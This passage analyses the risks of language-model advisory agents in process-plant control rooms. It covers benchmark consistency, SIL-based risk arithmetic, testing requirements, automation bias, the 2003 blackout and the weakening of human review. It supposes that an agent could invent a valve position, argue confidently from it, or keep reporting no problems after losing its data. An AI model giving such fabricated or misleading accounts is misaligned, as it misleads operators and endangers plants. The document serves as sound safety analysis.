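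*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores fall when they have to be right every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, sixteen answers in total, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92 percent.

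Astra's errors mostly fell on the same questions each time, so asking it again is nearly useless as a check. It answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and four tries raised its chance of at least one right answer only to 97.9 percent. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered only about 70 percent of questions correctly on all sixteen tries, but it did much better than that. Other models were less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the loss came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from answers that varied between tries.

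Success on one question also did not reliably predict success on its variants. Among the twelve best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. An agent that passes a test on one version of a fault may therefore fail on a slightly different one.

Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that had changed. The fouled reactor is this sort of problem. Misread pictures accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so an agent that receives the valve position as a number is probably safer than one that reads it off a trend chart.

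Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, and they gave the models no tools. These percentages are therefore not error rates for everyday work. They are better evidence about how errors repeat than about how often errors would occur in a control room.

### From a bad recommendation to an accident

A plant's protections keep most errors from becoming accidents. Engineers estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the yearly number of dangerous situations by the probability that each protection fails.

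Consider a plant without an agent. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, does not let a plant assume that its ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.088 a year. It credits an operator's response to an alarm from that system with stopping at most nine in ten. If the safety instrumented system then fails once in 100 demands, the expected number of accidents is

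0.088 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00009 a year

This is just within the target of 0.0001 accidents per year, or one in 10,000 years, that Lundteigen (2026) uses in a worked example in *Functional Safety*.

Now add an agent that makes 2,000 recommendations a year. Suppose that 0.5 percent of them are hazardous, meaning that they would cause an accident if nothing stopped them, and that the operator's review stops 90 percent of those. The numbers are illustrative:

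- 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 hazardous recommendations a year
- 10 × 0.1 = 1 that the operator accepts
- 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year

The agent alone would cause one accident a century, 100 times the target. The safety system would also have to act about once a year, instead of about once in 114 years. Lundteigen says a safety system's specification must record the assumed sources and rate of demands on it. A plant that adds an agent without revising those assumptions is relying on a safety system designed for different conditions.

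The standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. Lundteigen gives these ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (one demand a year or more) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
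| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The agent's 0.5 percent measures something different from a SIL 2 figure, though it looks like one. A safety system fails by missing a demand that something else has created, whereas an agent's hazardous advice creates a demand. The levels also set requirements for design, software and working practices, and the current edition of the standard does not permit AI in safety functions.

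With one demand a year, the safety system would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to meet the target. That is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and in borderline cases Lundteigen chooses the stricter level. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate. Improving the agent instead would mean reducing its rate of hazardous advice a hundredfold, to no more than once in 20,000 recommendations, even ignoring the plant's existing risk.

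The right-hand column of the table uses failures per hour because frequent demands change the calculation. Suppose the safety system develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year and technicians test it once a year. A fault then lasts six months on average, so the system is faulty 0.01 of the time, the figure used above. If the operator's review stops only half of the hazardous recommendations, which is plausible for a busy operator, the system faces five demands a year. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.05 accidents a year, but accidents of this kind can't happen more often than the system fails, which is 0.02 times a year. More frequent testing would also help less than before, because a real demand would usually expose the fault before the next test.

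### When errors share a cause

These multiplications assume that the protections fail independently. Under the fuel-storage guidance, a safeguard counts as a layer of protection only if it is independent of the other layers and of the initiating event. An operator's check of the agent's advice is not independent if it relies on the same stuck sensor that caused the agent's error.

Suppose that 2 of the 10 hazardous recommendations each year come from a faulty instrument that the operator also relies on, and that review stops neither. Review still stops 90% of the other 8, so the safety system faces 2.8 demands a year instead of 1. Suppose also that once every five years the same false information leads the operator to bypass the safety system, much as the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water. Those cases alone would cause 0.2 accidents a year, 20 times the earlier total,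 however reliable the safety system is.

If the errors in a thirty-step diagnosis share causes and tend to occur together, they spoil fewer diagnoses, because more of the errors fall in the same one. This is why Astra beat the 70 percent that independence would predict. Shared causes have the opposite effect on layers of protection, where only one layer has to work, because they can make all the layers fail together.

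A second language model is not automatically an independent layer. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three competing companies on a family of four spatial-reasoning questions. Fifteen of the models failed the same variant, although the models rarely failed the other three. Software that assists the operator is not a separate layer either. Under the fuel-storage guidance, aids for filling tanks count as part of the operator's own performance, and analysts should look for operators who have come to rely on them.

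### How much testing would be enough

In principle, tests could show that an agent gives hazardous advice less than once in 20,000 times. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that an agent with a failure probability of p would get through by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

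(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the requirement is

n ≥ 3/p, approximately

For a failure rate of one in 20,000, that means 60,000 trials without a failure. At 2,000 recommendations a year, collecting them in live operation would take thirty years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 95,000 trials.

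A simulator could run 60,000 one-minute trials in six weeks. The larger obstacle is that the agent has to stay the same. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a different set of documents makes it a different system, and strictly the count starts again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 had a 50 percent consistency score over the sixteen answers, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had 74 percent. This large improvement also shows that a count of successes with one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform. Koelemij points out that the plant's equipment, operating conditions and data quality change too.

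The trials must also resemble the situations the agent will meet. Suppose one recommendation in 100 concerns an abnormal event. If all 60,000 trials come from routine operation, an agent could pass every one and still be wrong about every abnormal event, which would mean 20 wrong recommendations a year. A representative set would include about 600 abnormal events. Passing all of those would show a failure probability below 0.5 percent for abnormal events, a much weaker limit than the one in 20,000 for the whole set.

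Repetition can also inflate the count. A tester could reach 60,000 runs by running 100 scenarios 600 times each. If the agent tends to repeat its errors, as Astra did, those runs may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would support an upper bound of 3 percent on the error rate.

### Operators make mistakes too

Operators caused accidents long before language models existed, so it would be unfair to compare an agent with a person who never errs. The fuel-storage guidance limits how reliable a plant may claim its operators' alarm response is, in effect assuming that the operator fails at least one time in ten, though this is not a measured error rate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people answering the original question in each family were wrong 9.2 percent of the time, and twelve of the 18 models had a lower error rate on a single try across all the questions. The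 comparison somewhat favours the people, because Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three of four people had solved. However, the people worked without calculators. They also answered each question only once, so the study does not show how consistent they would have been.

Analysts estimate how many errors people in a plant will make on a task each year by multiplying the number of times they do it by the probability of an error each time. Specialists can use methods such as THERP and HEART to estimate that probability for particular tasks and conditions. If operators made 2,000 decisions a year and 1 percent were hazardous, they would make 20 hazardous decisions. The agent in the example makes 10, and review reduces those to 1. On these numbers, refusing to use the agent would be more dangerous than using it.

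But the calculation treats every decision alike. Let h be the probability that the operator alone decides wrongly, and a the probability that the agent's advice is wrong. Let m be the probability that the operator accepts wrong advice, and r the probability that the operator wrongly rejects good advice. If an operator who rejects wrong advice then acts correctly, the probability of a wrong decision with the agent is

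a · m + (1 − a) · r

An agent can improve routine decisions and still make abnormal ones worse, as these illustrative values show:

| | Routine decisions | Abnormal events |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone is wrong (h) | 1% | 10% |
| Agent is wrong (a) | 0.5% | 20% |
| Operator accepts wrong advice (m) | 10% | 50% |
| Operator rejects good advice (r) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Operator with agent is wrong | 0.15% | 11.6% |

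With 1,980 routine decisions and 20 in abnormal events a year, the total number of wrong decisions falls from about 22 to about 5, but the number in abnormal events rises slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3. Whether the plant is safer depends on how many of the routine errors would have done harm.

A fair comparison would therefore put the same crews through the same faults with and without the agent, with equal time and information. It would have to include rare faults, count errors that the crew corrected in time, and weight the rest by their consequences. Crews might well do better with the agent, since people and models tend to make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. They also found that people did well at reading text in images and counting objects, which were among the models' weakest tasks.

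The comparison would also have to cover more than one plant. An operator's misunderstanding usually affects one plant for one shift, but a flaw in a model can produce the same bad advice at every plant that uses it.

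## How automation weakens an operator's authority

When a flaw in a model produces the same bad advice at many plants, each plant depends on an operator to notice and overrule it. Operators usually have the right to do that, but at the fouled reactor they also need to know the valve position and what it implies. They need time to work this out before the interlock acts, and the skill to recognise fouling and cut the feed by a sensible amount. They must also be willing to go against the agent, knowing that an unnecessary cut reduces production and that they will have to explain it.

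Automation can take away the information, time, skill or willingness an operator needs to make a decision, even when the plant's rules still leave that decision to the operator. Most of the evidence is older than language models and comes from plants, aircraft and simulators with much simpler software.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks that nobody could specify well enough for a computer, which tend to be the hardest. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, usually because something abnormal has happened, but the automation now does the ordinary work they used to practise on.

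Crews get much less practice at handling upsets when automation deals with most of them. Suppose a plant has ten upsets a year, split evenly among five crews, so that each crew handles two. If automation deals with nine of the ten, each crew handles an average of one every five years, and only when the automation has failed to resolve it.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Operators of the most reliable systems almost never intervene, so they may need the most training, although a manager looking for savings would probably expect them to need the least.

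*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three technology-dependent fields and found that the ironies of automation remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation, each of which can also enlarge the problem it was meant to reduce.

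### Information

Researchers usually describe an operator's grasp of a plant as situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley formalised. It has three levels, which Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, call perception, comprehension and projection. At the reactor:

- Perception is seeing that the cooling valve is 97 percent open.
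- Comprehension is understanding that the reactor has almost no cooling left in reserve.
- Projection is expecting the temperature to keep rising until the interlock closes the feed.

An operator can have the first without the other two. All the readings may be on the screen, and the operator may even have read them aloud, without anyone working out what they mean.

Automation can keep an operator from perceiving a fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it can no longer compensate. At the fouled reactor, the temperature looked perfect until the valve was almost fully open.

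People are also bad at watching for rare faults. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write readings in a log is an old way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

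The operator also has to keep track of the automation itself. Endsley's slides on automation list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg. The crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew what number they had entered but not what the autopilot would do with it. A reactor operator could be similarly wrong about whether an agent has only proposed a feed cut or has already made it.

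Other factors also erode awareness, and may matter more than automation. Chen and colleagues analysed 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants, dated 2007 to 2021, and identified training quality and stress as the main causes of lost awareness. Because their model is based on written reports, its results are more useful for deciding what to examine than for ranking the causes.

### Time

Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they formed predictions and tentative decisions, such as "the valve has been creeping open, so cut the feed if the temperature moves".

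Suppose an operator spends one of the six minutes between the reactor's alarm and its interlock reading the agent's recommendation, two finding the valve's history and one deciding. That leaves two minutes for the feed cut to work, which is probably too little. An operator who had been following the valve could have acted almost at once. Both operators formally have the right to decide for the full six minutes, but for the one who hadn't been following the valve, that right may be useful only for the first two or three.

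Checking a computer's decision can take longer than making one. Bainbridge notes that a computer is often installed because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. She also describes an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work.

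Operators never had usable authority over faults that develop within seconds. Bainbridge argues that these faults require a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The reactor is a harder case because six minutes is long enough for a company to give the task to a person, who may still fail because the time is so short.

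### Skill

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These physical skills fade without use, so Bainbridge warned that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The loss of skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the temperature swings after the operator cuts the feed, they have to work out whether the fault or the cut caused it.

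Operators also lose knowledge of the process when they rarely use it, and some never gain it, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. "Ironies of Automation" (1983) raised the concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Most of that next generation has since retired or is close to retirement.

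Advice causes a similar problem even when the operator carries out every action. Bainbridge expected people following a computer's instructions to react more slowly than people who had worked out the sequence themselves, and to get no practice at thinking. She also speculated that a very clear display might teach less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to work on its meaning. This concern applies directly to an agent that turns a confusing set of trends into one clear paragraph.

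Direct evidence of skill loss among professionals using AI is scarce, and the best-known recent study comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The comparison uses the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer.

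The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent across 1,443 patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true change could be small or very large. Exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection in an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69.

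The study shows that experienced doctors found fewer adenomas in unassisted examinations after AI arrived, but it cannot show that they had lost skill. It had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could have contributed. For this reason, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The doctors might also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to software marking suspicious spots. A plant would treat these two problems differently, because practice restores a lost skill, while carelessness may disappear as soon as the operator knows that the software is off.

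Colonoscopy is also a poor match for fault diagnosis because a doctor searches images many times a week, whereas an operator may see fouling once in several years. Skill at a rare task could fade faster because operators have less practice to begin with, or automation could make little difference because they were never good at it. The Polish results do not show which is more likely.

### Willingness to overrule

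Operators' willingness to take over from automation depends partly on their skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators were confident they could run the process themselves. Operators who doubt that they could take over have a good reason to leave the automation alone, even when they suspect it is wrong.

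Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation without adequate checking. An operator who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, and one who misses a problem that the automation did not report makes an error of omission. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of nuclear weapons, describes the bias as people "surrendering their judgment to the system".

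*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested the effects of automated aids on a task much like an operator's. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system and dealt with its faults. Some worked without help, while others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended what to do, or one that could also carry out the repair. After a period of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, which participants could have discovered by checking the system's readings.

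Some participants followed the wrong diagnosis with every version of the aid, including the one that only diagnosed. Leaving the choice of action to a person therefore did not prevent the bias. In a second experiment, some of the people who went wrong had not checked all the relevant readings. Others had checked them but discounted the contradiction, and others had looked at the right readings without taking in what they meant. Requiring an operator to open the valve display before approving a setpoint would help with the first failure, but not necessarily with the other two.

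Deference is not always irrational, which makes it difficult to train away. In the earlier illustrative comparison, the agent was wrong half as often as the unaided operator in routine decisions and twice as often in abnormal events. If their errors are independent and each decision has only two options, then exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The probability that it is the agent is

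- routine decisions: (0.995 × 0.01) / (0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) ≈ 67 percent
- abnormal events: (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 31 percent

With 1,980 routine decisions and 20 abnormal ones a year, the operator would disagree with the agent about 30 times in routine work and 5 times in abnormal events. The agent would be right in most of these disagreements over the year. An operator who learned from this to defer would be wrong in more than two-thirds of the disagreements during abnormal events.

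### How much of the job the automation does

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should ask which functions they are automating, and how far. They distinguished four, each of which can have a low or a high level of automation:

| Function | Lower level at the reactor | Higher level at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The console shows every reading | Software selects the readings that matter |
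| Analysing it | Software plots the valve's trend | Software names fouling as the cause |
| Choosing an action | Software lists several responses | Software picks a feed cut and proceeds unless the operator vetoes it |
| Acting | The operator enters the new setpoint | Software writes it to the controller |

The levels can differ between functions. A computer may make the diagnosis while a person chooses the response without help. An agent in advisory mode automates nothing in the last row but may automate much of the other three.

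Early evidence that this matters came from a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system (software that applies rules written by specialists), whose share of the decision ranged from none to all. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control during normal work lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

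In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found a wider pattern, in which more automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes this pattern, which is named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a computer does more within a function or takes on later functions.

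The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment and let C be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and D the number in which it had the lower one. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

With three degrees of automation there are three pairs. If performance after a failure gets worse at every step, then C = 0, D = 3 and τ = −1. The averages across experiments were:

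| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment strongly fits the pattern, with a τ of −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. These figures measure the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. A τ of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of two seconds or two minutes, a difference that would matter a great deal at the reactor.

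The penalty looked much larger in experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, where the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. If that is right, an operator is in a much stronger position when the agent reports "the wall is fouled" than when it recommends "cut the feed to 7". Advisory mode allows both. However, the −0.90 comes from just two laboratory experiments, both by the same research group, so it is a reason for designers to be careful at this boundary but a weak basis for a rule.

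### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The failure began in Ohio, on the utility FirstEnergy's network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon in detail.

FirstEnergy's control-room alarms stopped working at about 14:14, and the operators got no warning of the failure. They continued to take the absence of alarms as a sign that the network was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it. Computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not check with the operators whether they had come back.

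At that point the first major line had already been out for about two minutes. According to BTW Media, the network was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, and the line failed at 15:05:41 after touching a tree. Two more lines failed in the next 36 minutes. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. About an hour after the first line failed, the failures began to spread faster than anyone could stop them.

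Throughout the afternoon, the operators had the authority to prevent the blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the investigators' conclusion that FirstEnergy could have stopped it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would have meant deliberately cutting off customers, which no operator would do on a network that appeared to be fine. The operators did not know that they had about an hour to act.

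The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that one of the operators was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for support. He had no good way to see what would happen next. The Task Force lists "inadequate situational awareness" at FirstEnergy among the main causes, and notes in particular that the company did not use an effective contingency analysis, a calculation of whether the network could survive its next failure. In Endsley's terms, the alarms supported perception and the missing analysis would have supported projection.

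BTW Media warns against blaming this on one defective program alone, because planning, maintenance and coordination had failed too. If the trees had been trimmed, the dead alarms might have caused only embarrassment. A plant with an agent could still face a similar failure. An agent that stops receiving data and keeps reporting no problems gives the operator no warning, unlike one whose answers are obviously absurd.

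### Responsibility without control

Press coverage of the blackout tended to focus on the control-room operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quoted the finding that they "took no action" that might have contained it. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) put "operator error" first in its list of causes. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. "Took no action" suggests that the operators chose not to act, but they did not know there was a decision to make.

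*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of individuals, groups and organisations. It rejects explanations such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. This is sensible, because a company can change its tree-trimming programme. However, the operators did not have the same control as the company. They could have asked more questions about the phone calls, but only the company could have arranged for them to be alerted when the alarms failed.

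Responsibility tends to stay with the operator because the operator performs the last recorded action. If the operator at the reactor accepts the 75 °C setpoint, the control system will record the time, the change and a user name. It probably won't record that the agent had invented the valve position, that the operator had four minutes left or that nobody on the shift had dealt with fouling before. An investigator who starts from that record will find a person who made the wrong decision, and may not look for other causes.

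Investigators would be fairer if they asked whether the operator could have known that the advice was wrong, had time to act on that knowledge, and was trained to do both. When the answers are no, responsibility belongs mainly with whoever decided on the staffing, the training and the software. Holding operators responsible may make them check more carefully when checking is possible, as some managers would argue, but it can't give them a missing reading or more time. Bainbridge described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires.

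### When automation helps

These problems don't show that operators would be safer with less automation. Horowitz and colleagues, who worry about automation bias, also say that automation has made nuclear plants and airliners safer and more reliable. The most consistent finding in the meta-analysis was that automation improves performance while it works, which is most of the time. *Impact of automation*, Balfe and Wilson's experiment on rail signalling, found that reported workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions.

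Whether help is useful depends partly on workload. Bainbridge describes research in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. An operator with one reactor and a quiet shift may gain little from an agent and lose practice, but during an alarm flood the same operator may be unable to exercise authority without help.

More automation does not always reduce awareness, either. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Awareness was higher when the computer selected the action, the opposite of what the boundary between analysing and choosing would suggest. People recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Performance was also worse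 when person and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. An agent that brainstorms with the operator may therefore work less well as a compromise than it sounds.

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* is that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator with four degrees of automation in their procedures. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews handled failures no worse.

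Wickens and colleagues answered that this was not a proper test. The failure in the simulator was a plant valve that did not close, while the automated procedures kept working correctly, so there was little reason to expect the automation to make crews worse at handling it. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

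These are good objections, and the one about the valve is the most important for language-model agents, which characteristically fail by giving wrong advice themselves. But Jamieson and Skraaning have other evidence. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. They searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined each one, they concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. Trained crews working together on a realistic plant may be considerably harder to push out of the loop than students working alone. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

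An experiment on a simulated chemical plant gives the most practical indication of what kind of help to offer operators. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, to handle three faults at a formaldehyde plant. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their consequences and listed short recovery steps.

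In the two simpler faults, the group with the AI system reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The third fault, where participants most needed help, set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor. In that fault, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any measure of the outcome, although with about 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The clearest improvement in the third fault came from prioritising the alarms, so that participants saw fewer of them and made the diagnosis themselves. This reduced errors compared with the ordinary alarms.

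## Human review of language-model advice

The usual remedy for hallucination is to have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. In a plant that person is the operator, but relying on the agent can leave the operator with less of the information, time, skill and willingness needed to check its output. The two barriers therefore make each other worse, because regular use of a model that hallucinates tends to weaken the careful review it needs.

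Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are unsafe, and d the share of those unsafe proposals that the reviewer catches. The share of all proposals that are unsafe and still win approval is

p(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5 percent and d is 80 percent. The rate of unsafe approvals is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. If the supplier delivers a better model that lowers p to 1 percent, and the operators stay as watchful as before, the rate falls to 0.2 percent. But if rarer errors make the operators less watchful and d drops to 30 percent, the rate is 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7 percent. In that case, an 80 percent reduction in p reduces unsafe approvals by only 30 percent.

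A smaller improvement in p could do harm. If p falls only to 2 percent and d drops to 40 percent, p(1 − d) rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. This can happen only when the new p is higher than the old p(1 − d), because the new result can't exceed the new p, which is the result when reviewers approve everything unread.

The formula gives a share, so the number of proposals also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. A plant could get a similar result if it asks a better agent for advice more often.

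### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

No study appears to have measured how operators' d changes with p when the advice comes from a language model. Such an experiment would be expensive because, at a p of 1 percent, researchers would need about 3,000 reviewed proposals to observe 30 unsafe ones. Most experiments therefore make a quarter to a half of the advice wrong. Their reviewers see errors often and may be more alert than an operator who sees one every few months.

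The closest evidence comes from studies of people searching for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most 10 percent of the images they search. Researchers tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only one, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

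*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. They missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer, and in one experiment they missed over half when 10 percent of the items were targets. In that case, combining more people's judgements made the result worse, because a majority vote amplifies the typical person's errors. A second reviewer may therefore add little if both reviewers expect the agent to be right.

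Reviewers do not have to be lazy for this to happen. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10 percent of the sound ratings. Applied to 1,000 proposals from a plant agent, those rates would give:

- with p at 5 percent, 22 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones
- with p at 1 percent, about 4 justified objections and 99 mistaken ones

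If an operator's objections are mistaken 24 times in 25, the operator would reasonably start to object less often, and d would fall. The labelling experiments fit this explanation, because false alarms also became less common as targets became rarer.

Experiments with automated advice have produced less consistent results. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no significant overall effect of reliability on how often people rejected wrong advice. With the most transparent display, however, people rejected wrong advice less often if the automation was usually right. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that earlier research showed people depending more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted.

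Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found something similar with a generative tool. They showed 577 US adults a diagram-drawing tool that failed at one, three or five of ten tasks, then asked what they would pay to use it for a chance at a 50-cent reward. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates participants had just seen, the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have expected lower success rates, since they had to write their own instructions for the tool. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to spot its mistakes.

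*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) suggests that experts can handle rare errors well. In its trial, an image-reading AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 predictions (2.3 percent), and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That count leaves out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so it does not give d directly, and the AI was not a language model. But the pathologists could see the tissue image, as an operator can see the instruments.

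The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. A drop from 80 to 30 percent is a guess, and a plant could prevent some of it by paying for more careful review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy, so preventing the drop would get harder as the agent improved.

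### What language adds

Older decision aids gave the operator a light, a number or the name of a fault. A language-model agent also gives reasons, in the confident prose of a good engineer. At the fouled reactor, those reasons could rest on the invented valve position. If the operator asks whether the agent is sure, the answer is likely to be a fuller argument from the same false premise, because the invented figure is still in the prompt. A follow-up question adds evidence only if it makes the agent query the historian again, even though asking it feels like checking.

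A language model's answer may be mostly true, which makes any false part harder to find. The University of Oxford reports that in a study of health advice, language models often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart.

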